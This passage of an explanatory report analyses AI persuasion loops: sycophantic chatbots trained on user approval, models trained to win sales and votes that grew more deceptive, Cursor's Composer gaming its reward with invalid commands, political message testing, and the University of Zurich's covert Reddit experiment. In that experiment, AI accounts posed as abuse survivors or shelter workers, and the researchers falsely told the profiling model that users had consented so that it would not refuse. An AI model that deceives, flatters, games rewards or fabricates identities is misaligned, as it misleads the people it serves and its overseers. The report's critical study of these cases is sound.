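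Average ratings help even less. If the targeted users enjoy the harmful replies and the others notice no change, the average goes up. In a trial on a small group of users, like the one OpenAI ran, this would look like an improvement.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that both problems occur outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47% chance of seeing no such case.

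The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use and therefore has a large effect on the overall average.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the risky ones received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even where the transcript contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where people had acted against their own values, but regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases, so these were often people who had realised that something had gone wrong. Most of those who had come to believe something false had not realised it, so a company relying on their ratings would wrongly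 conclude that the conversations had gone well.

This doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke bad replies, and found that the replies the reward model scored highest were about the same as the rest. A company can therefore avoid the full effect of training on raw user approval, but this reward model did little to prevent the problem.

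### Models trained to win sales and votes

Approval within a chat is a fairly mild goal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete with a rival for customers, voters and social media users. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, real product descriptions, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages. A language model then played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning messages. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

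They then tested each trained model against its untrained version on new items, and had GPT-4o compare the messages with the original material to find false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the version that learned from comments. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
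|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model both won and deceived more often, despite instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

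El and Zou's headline figures are more dramatic than those in their table, partly because they are relative changes. A rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% is reported as a 188.6% increase. With 1,024 test items, that is a substantial change, from about 17 deceptive posts to 49. But Qwen's 40% rise in misleading sales pitches is a change from about 9 pitches to 13. The headline figures also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two come from different training methods, and the election figures combine results from different models.

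When El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, income and education, the models again won more often after training. Misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average. Populist rhetoric rose by 10% with the life stories and 19% with the basic facts. El and Zou count populism as a fault, which is debatable because a candidate can attack an elite without saying anything false.

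The simulated audience also made deception unusually easy. It saw only the two messages, not the product description or the article, so a false claim could gain votes but not lose them. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish invented claims, and suggest testing this.

In the one check with people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. Simulated customers can therefore be good enough to train a model to write text that real customers prefer. A seller could improve its pitches over thousands of simulated rounds before contacting any customers, and a reviewer who watched only the live campaign would miss most of that training.

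### Who starts the next round

None of these systems was a persuasion loop that ran entirely by itself. OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals, started the training, decided to release the result and reversed that decision within days. Williams and colleagues, like El and Zou, trained their models in laboratories with simulated users, so their results show what such training can produce but not how often it happens. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's public service, OpenAI's system rejected the election material, but they found no comparable limits on sales or social media posts.

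Tests on real users have so far found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a live trial in which three versions of a chatbot each answered at least a million prompts.

This 2025 paper compared versions of a chatbot trained with different weights on the chance that a user would leave a "Love" reaction. Versions with more weight got more of these reactions, mostly because the model's personality changed. The version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a friendly goodbye.

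The human role in retraining is shrinking in at least one product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its programming assistant, Composer, using users' responses. The company collects the responses, turns them into rewards, retrains the model, runs automated tests and releases the new version if the results are good. It can repeat this cycle as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the post to March 2026, gives two examples of this feedback: whether the user keeps a suggested edit and whether they send a dissatisfied reply.

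In a trial, users kept about 2% more of the updated model's edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed and corrected both problems.

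Composer writes code and isn't designed to persuade, but the same method could train a chatbot that gives advice or sells things. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise that its April update had gone wrong. A company releasing a version every five hours could release about 14 in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. People could still stop the process, but they would be supervising a running loop instead of approving each new model.

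Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to cheat successfully, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving than a simulation. This is plausible for programming, where broken code soon causes trouble. It is less reassuring for personal advice, because the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs tended to give the conversation a thumbs-up.

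## Political messages selected by measured changes of opinion

A persuader can measure whether a message changes minds by asking people their opinion after they have seen it and comparing their answers with those of similar people who haven't. American political campaigns already choose advertisements this way, and researchers have used the same measurement to train chatbots. For a loop meant to change opinions, this is about the best feedback signal available, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked the message. But measuring opinion change is expensive, and using it as feedback improves some persuaders much more than others.

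### Campaigns that test their own advertisements

Swayable is an American company that tests political videos. A campaign uploads several ads, and Swayable's software randomly shows each survey participant either one of them or an unrelated public service film, such as one about texting while driving. Participants then rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to vote for the candidate. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 of the company's tests of candidate videos from the 2018 and 2020 elections. The tests covered 617 ads from 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, and about half a million participants. Because the archive was complete, campaigns couldn't leave out tests of ads that had failed.

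| Election | Average effect of an ad on vote choice (percentage points) | Standard deviation of true effects between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. The differences between ads were small, but an ad one standard deviation above average was still about 40% to 60% more persuasive than the average ad.

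Campaigns could save the cost of testing if experts could spot the better ads. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each ad for features that consultants and academics consider important, such as its tone, its speaker and whether it tried to make viewers angry. Hardly any feature predicted success consistently, and some that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested the judgment of political professionals and members of the public in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. Both groups predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, and the professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). In *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, the message-testing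 company Grow Progress quotes the paper's description of both groups as "barely better than chance".

If experience is such a poor guide, campaigns have good reason to keep testing their messages. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races before the 2018 election and in 20 of the 36 closest before the 2022 election. According to its report *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, by 2025 it was running tests for the overwhelming majority of campaigns in battleground districts.

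### The cost of learning which message works

Suppose that 50% of people support a policy after reading message A and 51% after reading message B. The standard formula for how many people to ask about each message is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two levels of support. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the messages are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 39,000 people per message. Hewitt and colleagues report that practitioners pay about $2.50 per participant, so the test would cost about $98,000 per message.

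By the same formula, telling a 1.0% click rate from a 1.1% rate takes about 163,000 views per message. That is four times as many observations, but the two tests would cost the same only if each view cost 60 cents. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, the click test would cost $1,630 per message, and the campaign would be buying those views anyway. This low cost helps explain why automated advertising learns from clicks, even though they are a poor proxy for changed opinions.

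Asking people their opinion beforehand makes the survey much cheaper. If one person rates a policy at 80 after seeing a message and another rates it at 30, most of that gap probably existed before either saw anything. A statistical model can remove that earlier difference. If the correlation between people's answers before and after is *ρ*, the number of people needed falls to 1 − *ρ*² times the original. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 19%, or about 7,500 people and $19,000 per message. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to contradict it.

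A campaign can also choose a message without being sure it is the better one. With only 1,000 people per message and no earlier answers, it would pick the better of A and B about 67% of the time. Using earlier answers with the same correlation of 0.9 would raise this to about 85%, for a total of $5,000. A bandit algorithm does the same when it favours a message that is only probably better.

If the ads' true effects and the errors in the tests both follow bell curves, airing the ad with the best result instead of a random one gains on average

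*m × r × s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, and *r* is the correlation between test results and true effects. *m* grows slowly with the number of options, from 0.56 for two to 1.03 for four and 1.63 for twelve.

In 2018 Swayable's tests had about 479 people per ad. If each person gave a yes-or-no answer, *r* would be about 0.52, and a campaign with four ads would gain 1.03 × 0.52 × 1.4, or 0.75 points, a third of the average ad's effect. In the 2020 presidential race, with 717 people per ad, the gain would be only 0.05 points, or 6% of the average effect, because the ads differed so little that the tests mostly measured noise. The real tests would have done somewhat better, since a scale from 0 to 10 contains more information than a yes or no.

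Hewitt and colleagues ran more detailed simulations, in which campaigns could choose how many ads to make and how many people to survey about them. They assumed that each new ad costs $15,000 and that untested advertising wins a vote for every $200. A campaign with $1 million would then win 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it, even after paying for the tests. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,000 more with it. Richer campaigns gain more because they can afford to test more ads and show the best one to more people. In these simulations, campaigns did best when they spent 10% to 13% of their budget on testing.

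These gains may be overestimated. The simulations assume that the standard deviation between ads is about 50% of the average effect, but for vote choice in 2020 it was about 40%. They also assume that the ad that wins in a survey keeps the same proportional advantage on election day, which, as far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested. According to the errata, the average effect is about 100 times as large in surveys as in a real campaign. Four of the article's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

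### Chatbots that learn from changed opinions

A chatbot can produce far more variations of a message than a campaign's film crew can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much data on changed opinions improves a chatbot's persuasiveness. The study involved about 77,000 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, chatted with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

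The researchers built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. In later experiments, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one that the reward model scored highest, without changing the chatbot itself. The researchers also trained chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

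| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Reward model choosing replies for open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
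| Imitating the most persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies (a small *s* in the formula above), so the reward model had less to choose from. They also note that their system chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so one that also varied the instructions might gain more.

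Imitation may have failed because a conversation can end in a large change of opinion for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's technique. Some people are easier to persuade than others, and a model that copies its conversations with easily persuaded people may learn nothing useful.

The data would cost about £100,000 before fees, assuming 56,283 nine-minute conversations at £12 an hour, roughly what the team paid participants in a later study. That is less than a campaign would pay to compare two messages by the strict standard above, and a model trained on the data can score any number of new replies. But someone who already uses a leading commercial model might gain more by waiting for its developer to release a better one. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, which the researchers attribute to changes in OpenAI's training.

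All these figures measure opinions about policies, which are probably easier to change than votes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### Conversation and tailoring

Conversation made persuasion considerably more effective in the 2025 study, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that smaller recent studies had found no advantage. Sample size may explain the discrepancy. With yes-or-no answers and no measure of participants' earlier opinions, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 4,400 people per group, so a study of a few hundred could easily miss it.

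It is less clear whether the back-and-forth itself helps. The fixed messages had 200 words, while the conversations averaged seven turns, so people who chatted probably read much more. Techniques that depend on responding to the other person did poorly. For example, chatbots told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about someone's experiences and listens without judgment, did worse than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, conversations in which human persuaders relied mainly on stories, values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts.

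Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points. The researchers tried three methods. One gave the chatbot the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The other two used this information and nine personal details, such as age and party, to train either the chatbot or the reward model. None added more than a point in any experiment. Detecting an effect of 0.43 points with yes-or-no answers takes more than 200,000 people per group, so a smaller study that finds no benefit from personalisation would not contradict this result.

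This comparison probably understates the value of knowing the audience, though, because a chatbot with no personal details can still answer the person's objections. The result shows that a file of facts about someone adds little to a conversation in which they are already explaining their views. A campaign that sends fixed messages can't adapt to what people say, so it might gain more from such a file.

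### More claims and more false claims

Each additional checkable claim a chatbot made was associated with about 0.3 points of extra opinion change. In the 2025 study, automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Letting the reward model choose the open models' replies lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points.

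Falsehood does not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot pushed to produce facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer who penalised false claims might not make a chatbot much less persuasive.

However, a loop that rewards only changed opinions would not include that penalty. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with the average of 9.4, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, up from 16%.

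### People who got the same feedback

The 2026 experiments, which compared AI with expert persuaders, also show how much people gain from measured changes of opinion. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, the AI beat members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6.

Before the main comparison, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public. Those who changed other people's opinions most advanced from each round to the next. The best tenth or so later moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for untested members of the public. Selection may not explain all of this large difference, because the winners also had more practice, more notice and better pay.

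The debaters got something closer to a training loop. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them could see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion, practise against the AI, and read what it would have written at any point in their old transcripts. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 2.5.

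This resembles the result for leading commercial models, which gained 0.6 points from the reward model. Persuaders who are already good, whether people or machines, seem to gain little from this kind of feedback. Weak ones can gain more, so such a loop may be most useful to people who have only a small, cheap model.

#### What the surveys miss

Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people from the political experiments who rated their opinions a second time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

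Opinion measured straight after a message is therefore a proxy too. A loop could learn to choose messages with strong but brief effects over messages with weaker, lasting ones. Hewitt and colleagues raise the same possibility for ads and say there is little evidence on whether the effects of some ads fade faster than those of others. A loop could measure opinions after six months instead, but then it would complete only about four rounds between US congressional elections.

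Changes in people's opinions may also not reliably predict what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically. For this reason, they had the AI in their donation trial discuss only what a gift achieves.

The AI outdid the canvassers in that trial by about three to one. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. But the stakes were low, since nobody could give more than £1.

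### Simulated voters

A campaign could avoid paying participants by using software to predict their reactions. It could have a language model play a voter with a given age, job and political history, or train a reward model on real people's answers.

Some evidence suggests that predicted reactions can be useful. In the sales experiment by El and Zou, real people preferred the trained model's text about as often as simulated customers had. But the experiment measured only preference, and a person can prefer a message without changing their mind. The reward model from the 2025 study is a better test for politics, because the researchers used its predictions to choose replies and then measured the effect of those replies on new people. The predictions clearly helped the open models and helped the leading ones a little.

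That reward model was trained on real conversations with similar British participants, on the same set of issues, from the previous few months. Predicting which messages will work is harder with a simulated voter that has no such data. Even political professionals with years of experience with voters predict this barely better than chance. If the messages that work change from one election to the next, a simulation built on old reactions may also become outdated without anyone noticing.

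Simulated voters also become less reliable the more a loop optimizes messages to score well with them. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts will tend to pick one that the simulation overrates. Testing the simulation on ordinary messages wouldn't reveal this problem, because the errors that matter are in the unusual messages the system selects.

Simulation therefore seems more useful for reducing the number of real tests than for replacing them. Testing 100 drafts on 1,000 people each would cost $250,000 at Swayable's prices. If a simulation narrowed them to five, testing those would cost $12,500. Even a mediocre simulation could pay for itself, as long as it kept at least one good draft.

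The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the 2026 experiments, does not allow the researchers to share most transcripts with outsiders. This is partly because the transcripts contain personal data, and partly because transcripts labelled with their effects on opinion could help somebody train a persuasive model.

### Where people were involved

People designed and ran all these studies, so the results show how much a loop might gain from measuring opinions, but they don't show whether an AI system could run one alone. Campaign staff chose the candidates to promote, made the ads and decided which to air. Swayable's software assigned viewers automatically, but only to keep the groups at their planned sizes. In the chatbot studies, researchers chose the issues, wrote the instructions and paid the participants. They also carried information from one round to the next by collecting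 conversations in one experiment and using them to train the reward model for another.

Software could take over much of this. Cursor already automates most of a similar cycle for its programming assistant, and an AI agent with a budget and an account on a survey platform could perhaps recruit participants and pay them. None of these studies tested that.

The chatbots replied to people in real time, and nobody read the replies first. A campaign choosing among four videos can easily keep a person in charge of that choice, which takes minutes and comes up rarely. But a chatbot that compares 12 possible replies at every turn makes thousands of such choices in a day of live conversations, so a campaign that wants the extra persuasive effect has to let it reply without human review.

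## The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a group of almost four million users on the discussion site Reddit, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply convinces a poster to reconsider, the poster publicly answers with a delta (∆), the forum's mark for a changed view. Software can read the deltas from the page, so a persuasion loop could use them as a feedback signal at almost no cost, whereas American campaigns have to pay survey participants for similar information.

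A delta is a proxy for persuasion, and it can mark a small concession. In one discussion, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave a delta to someone who raised factors the poster had ignored, but didn't concede that the proposal was wrong. A delta also doesn't show whether the new view lasts.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used more than 30 accounts to post AI-written arguments on the forum without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, they told the moderators, who complained to the university and asked it to block publication. In its first response, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block the paper, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated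 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, but an anonymous draft of their paper was already public.

### How the accounts produced a comment

The draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a process with six steps.

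1. A language model with web search filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, because at least one of the writing models knew nothing later.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them for topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the personalised condition only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
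4. The system wrote 16 candidate replies. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the guessed traits. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third condition, called "community aligned", used a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.
5. Another language model judged the candidates in pairs, in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
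6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than ten.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for the profiling step. In them, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably wanted to stop the model from refusing, and a model cannot check such a claim. According to Swissinfo, a data protection official was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law.

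Successful comments therefore shaped one of the three conditions, but they were posted before the experiment. The draft describes no step in which the accounts' own deltas changed what they wrote next. The accounts also conversed very little. A surviving archive holds 1,532 of their comments across 1,515 discussions, so they rarely commented twice in the same one.

This was an open loop with a person approving each message. The researchers set the goal and counted the deltas for their own analysis. Software could have closed the loop without human help by regularly updating the training data with comments that had earned deltas. It is unclear whether this would have made the accounts more persuasive, because the condition trained on past successes did worst.

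### The reported success rates

| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People on the forum | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The draft summarises this as three to six times the human rate. But the human rate is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who hurriedly wrote a sentence, while the system posted the best of 16 drafts. People and the system may also have replied to different kinds of posts, since people choose what to answer and the system skipped posts that needed recent knowledge.

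The draft also makes a fairer comparison, with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than 99% of these users and 98% of the experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. This evidence is stronger, but regular users still chose their own discussions, and nobody repeated the comparison with people and machines answering the same posts.

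Missing data is a more serious problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded posts that later disappeared, which left 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the exclusion inflated the success rate. In the worst case, if none of the excluded posts produced a delta, the average rate across the three conditions would fall from about 15% to under 7%. That would still be more than twice the human rate, but it is unclear from the draft whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts.

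Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study had no controls for trolls, other bots or the forum's reward system. Some of the posters the accounts "persuaded" may have been bots.

People on this forum have also asked for counterarguments, so they may be unusually willing to concede a point. Covert persuasion can be much weaker on people who haven't asked for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' view on an economic policy for eight weeks moved them by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

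The study was too small to show much about the effect of personalisation. The personalised and generic conditions differed by 1.2 percentage points. By the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 16,000 posts per condition, and the study had about 160. The controlled experiments described above have found that personal information adds little to persuasion.

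The community-aligned model did poorly, though its range overlaps slightly with the generic model's. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise gained almost nothing from imitation, and the same explanation may apply here, since some deltas come from posters who were already wavering. This condition also used one model while the others used three, which may explain some of the gap.

The figures make it plausible that AI comments can compete with those of the forum's better debaters, but the claim of a three- to sixfold advantage is much less certain. The draft reports that no forum user ever suggested the accounts' comments were AI-written. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, and according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, it improved its automated detection afterwards.

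### What the comments claimed

Some of the comments included invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the more than 1,700 comments it counted. One account called itself "a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape" and described being targeted at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another wrote "as a Black man" in a comment criticizing Black Lives Matter. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen first-hand the harm done by setting men against women.

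With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the comments, which let researchers count such claims. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. They used the language model Llama 3.3 to label each comment for references to identity, appeals to authority, agreement or disagreement, and signs of eight reasoning errors known from psychology.

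| Feature | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an identity for the writer | 657 | 42.9% |
| Refers to the other person's identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Appeals to outside sources, such as laws or studies | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Appeals to the writer's own experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Appeals to formal credentials | 59 | 3.9% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Concedes or partly agrees | 1,112 | 72.6% |
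| Uses a vivid case to suggest that something is common | 671 | 43.8% |

The claims about the writer matter most. A language model has no race, job or childhood, so any claim it makes to have one is false. If the labels are roughly right, the accounts made such claims in hundreds of comments. They seldom claimed formal credentials and far more often claimed experience, which is harder for a reader to check.

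Some of the other figures are less striking than they look. The forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it, so a high rate of disagreement is expected. The count of references to the other person's identity seems too high, because the paper's examples include comments that merely mention "teenagers" or "American tourists". Jaidka and Ahmed describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but they found it in 24% of comments, and four of the other seven errors were more common.

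Two people checked 400 of the labels for reasoning errors, and Jaidka and Ahmed used the corrections to improve the model's instructions. On a second attempt, the model agreed with the checkers about 95% of the time, but this was on the same sample, so Jaidka and Ahmed treat the figure as an upper bound. The check of the identity labels covered only 100 cases.

The archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment, so it can't be used to check whether personalised comments contained more invented identities. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't test which tactics earned deltas. They compared the comments with earlier studies of the forum, which found that most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, but they didn't compare them with human replies in the same discussions. Their analysis is good evidence that invented identities were common, but it provides no evidence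 that those identities helped persuade people.

### The defence and the objections

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. They argued that people on the forum ask to hear opposing views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they called the study "controlled, low-risk" and said its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. They also said that anyone could already use the same models, including people who wanted to manipulate elections or incite hatred.

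The moderators answered that people don't come to the forum to debate machines or to be experimented on. They also disputed that the study was necessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives no one, but it can't show whether a poster would give a new AI comment a delta, so the researchers had a case for a live test. Their case for running it without asking was weaker, since the moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

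The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, worried about damage to the forum, which depends on members believing they are talking to other people. Neither counting deltas nor reading individual comments would reveal this damage.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when a study can go ahead without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the value of the knowledge should outweigh the drawbacks. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She thinks the Zurich study also needed the moderators' permission,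 and that it probably wasn't low-risk, because posing as a trauma therapist may lead people to discuss traumatic events.

### What the reviewer was looking for

A researcher read every comment before it went out. According to the draft, this was to ensure that "no harmful or unethical content was published", and the researchers told the moderators in a note that they had checked that comments were not harmful. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called the comments "grade A slop" but noted that people had at least reviewed them.

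This was message approval, the strictest of the four kinds of human involvement, and it failed even though the reviewers had little to read. The archive averages about 13 comments a day over four months, with a median length of 226 words, so reading them would take perhaps 15 minutes a day. Unlike someone approving the diabetes trial's messages in advance, the reviewers also had the information they needed. Everyone on the team knew that no shelter worker had written the comment about the shelter.

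The comment from the supposed rape survivor is calm and agrees with the poster that women's suffering deserves attention. A reviewer looking for insults, threats or dangerous advice would find nothing to reject. The draft doesn't define "harmful" or "unethical", or give the number of comments the reviewers rejected. The reviewers may have overlooked the false identities, or considered them acceptable because they had already decided to conceal that the writer was a machine.

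The tournament may also have sent the reviewers more of these stories. Suppose that one draft in ten contains invented testimony and that the judging model always picks a draft that has some. With 16 drafts, there is an 81% chance that at least one contains it, so about 81% of the comments reaching the reviewers would contain it too. The draft paper doesn't say what the judge was told to look for, but selecting for persuasiveness will make anything persuasive more common, including lies that the reviewers have no instruction to catch.

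A rule against first-person claims of identity or experience would have been easy to apply and would have stopped the worst comments. It would not have addressed the profiling or the concealment, which a reviewer can't detect by reading a comment.

404 Media reports that the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the rules. According to Pursuit, the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without seeking approval. The university later promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

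Even a stricter committee might have missed the invented identities. Hurst says that she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee reviews a plan before any comments are written, so in this experiment only the researchers approving the comments could have caught those claims before publication.

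## Influence campaigns run by AI agents in simulation

The Zurich accounts mostly worked separately. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes a more ambitious operation. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, operate with minimal human oversight and can work across several platforms. One person could run thousands of invented personas this way.

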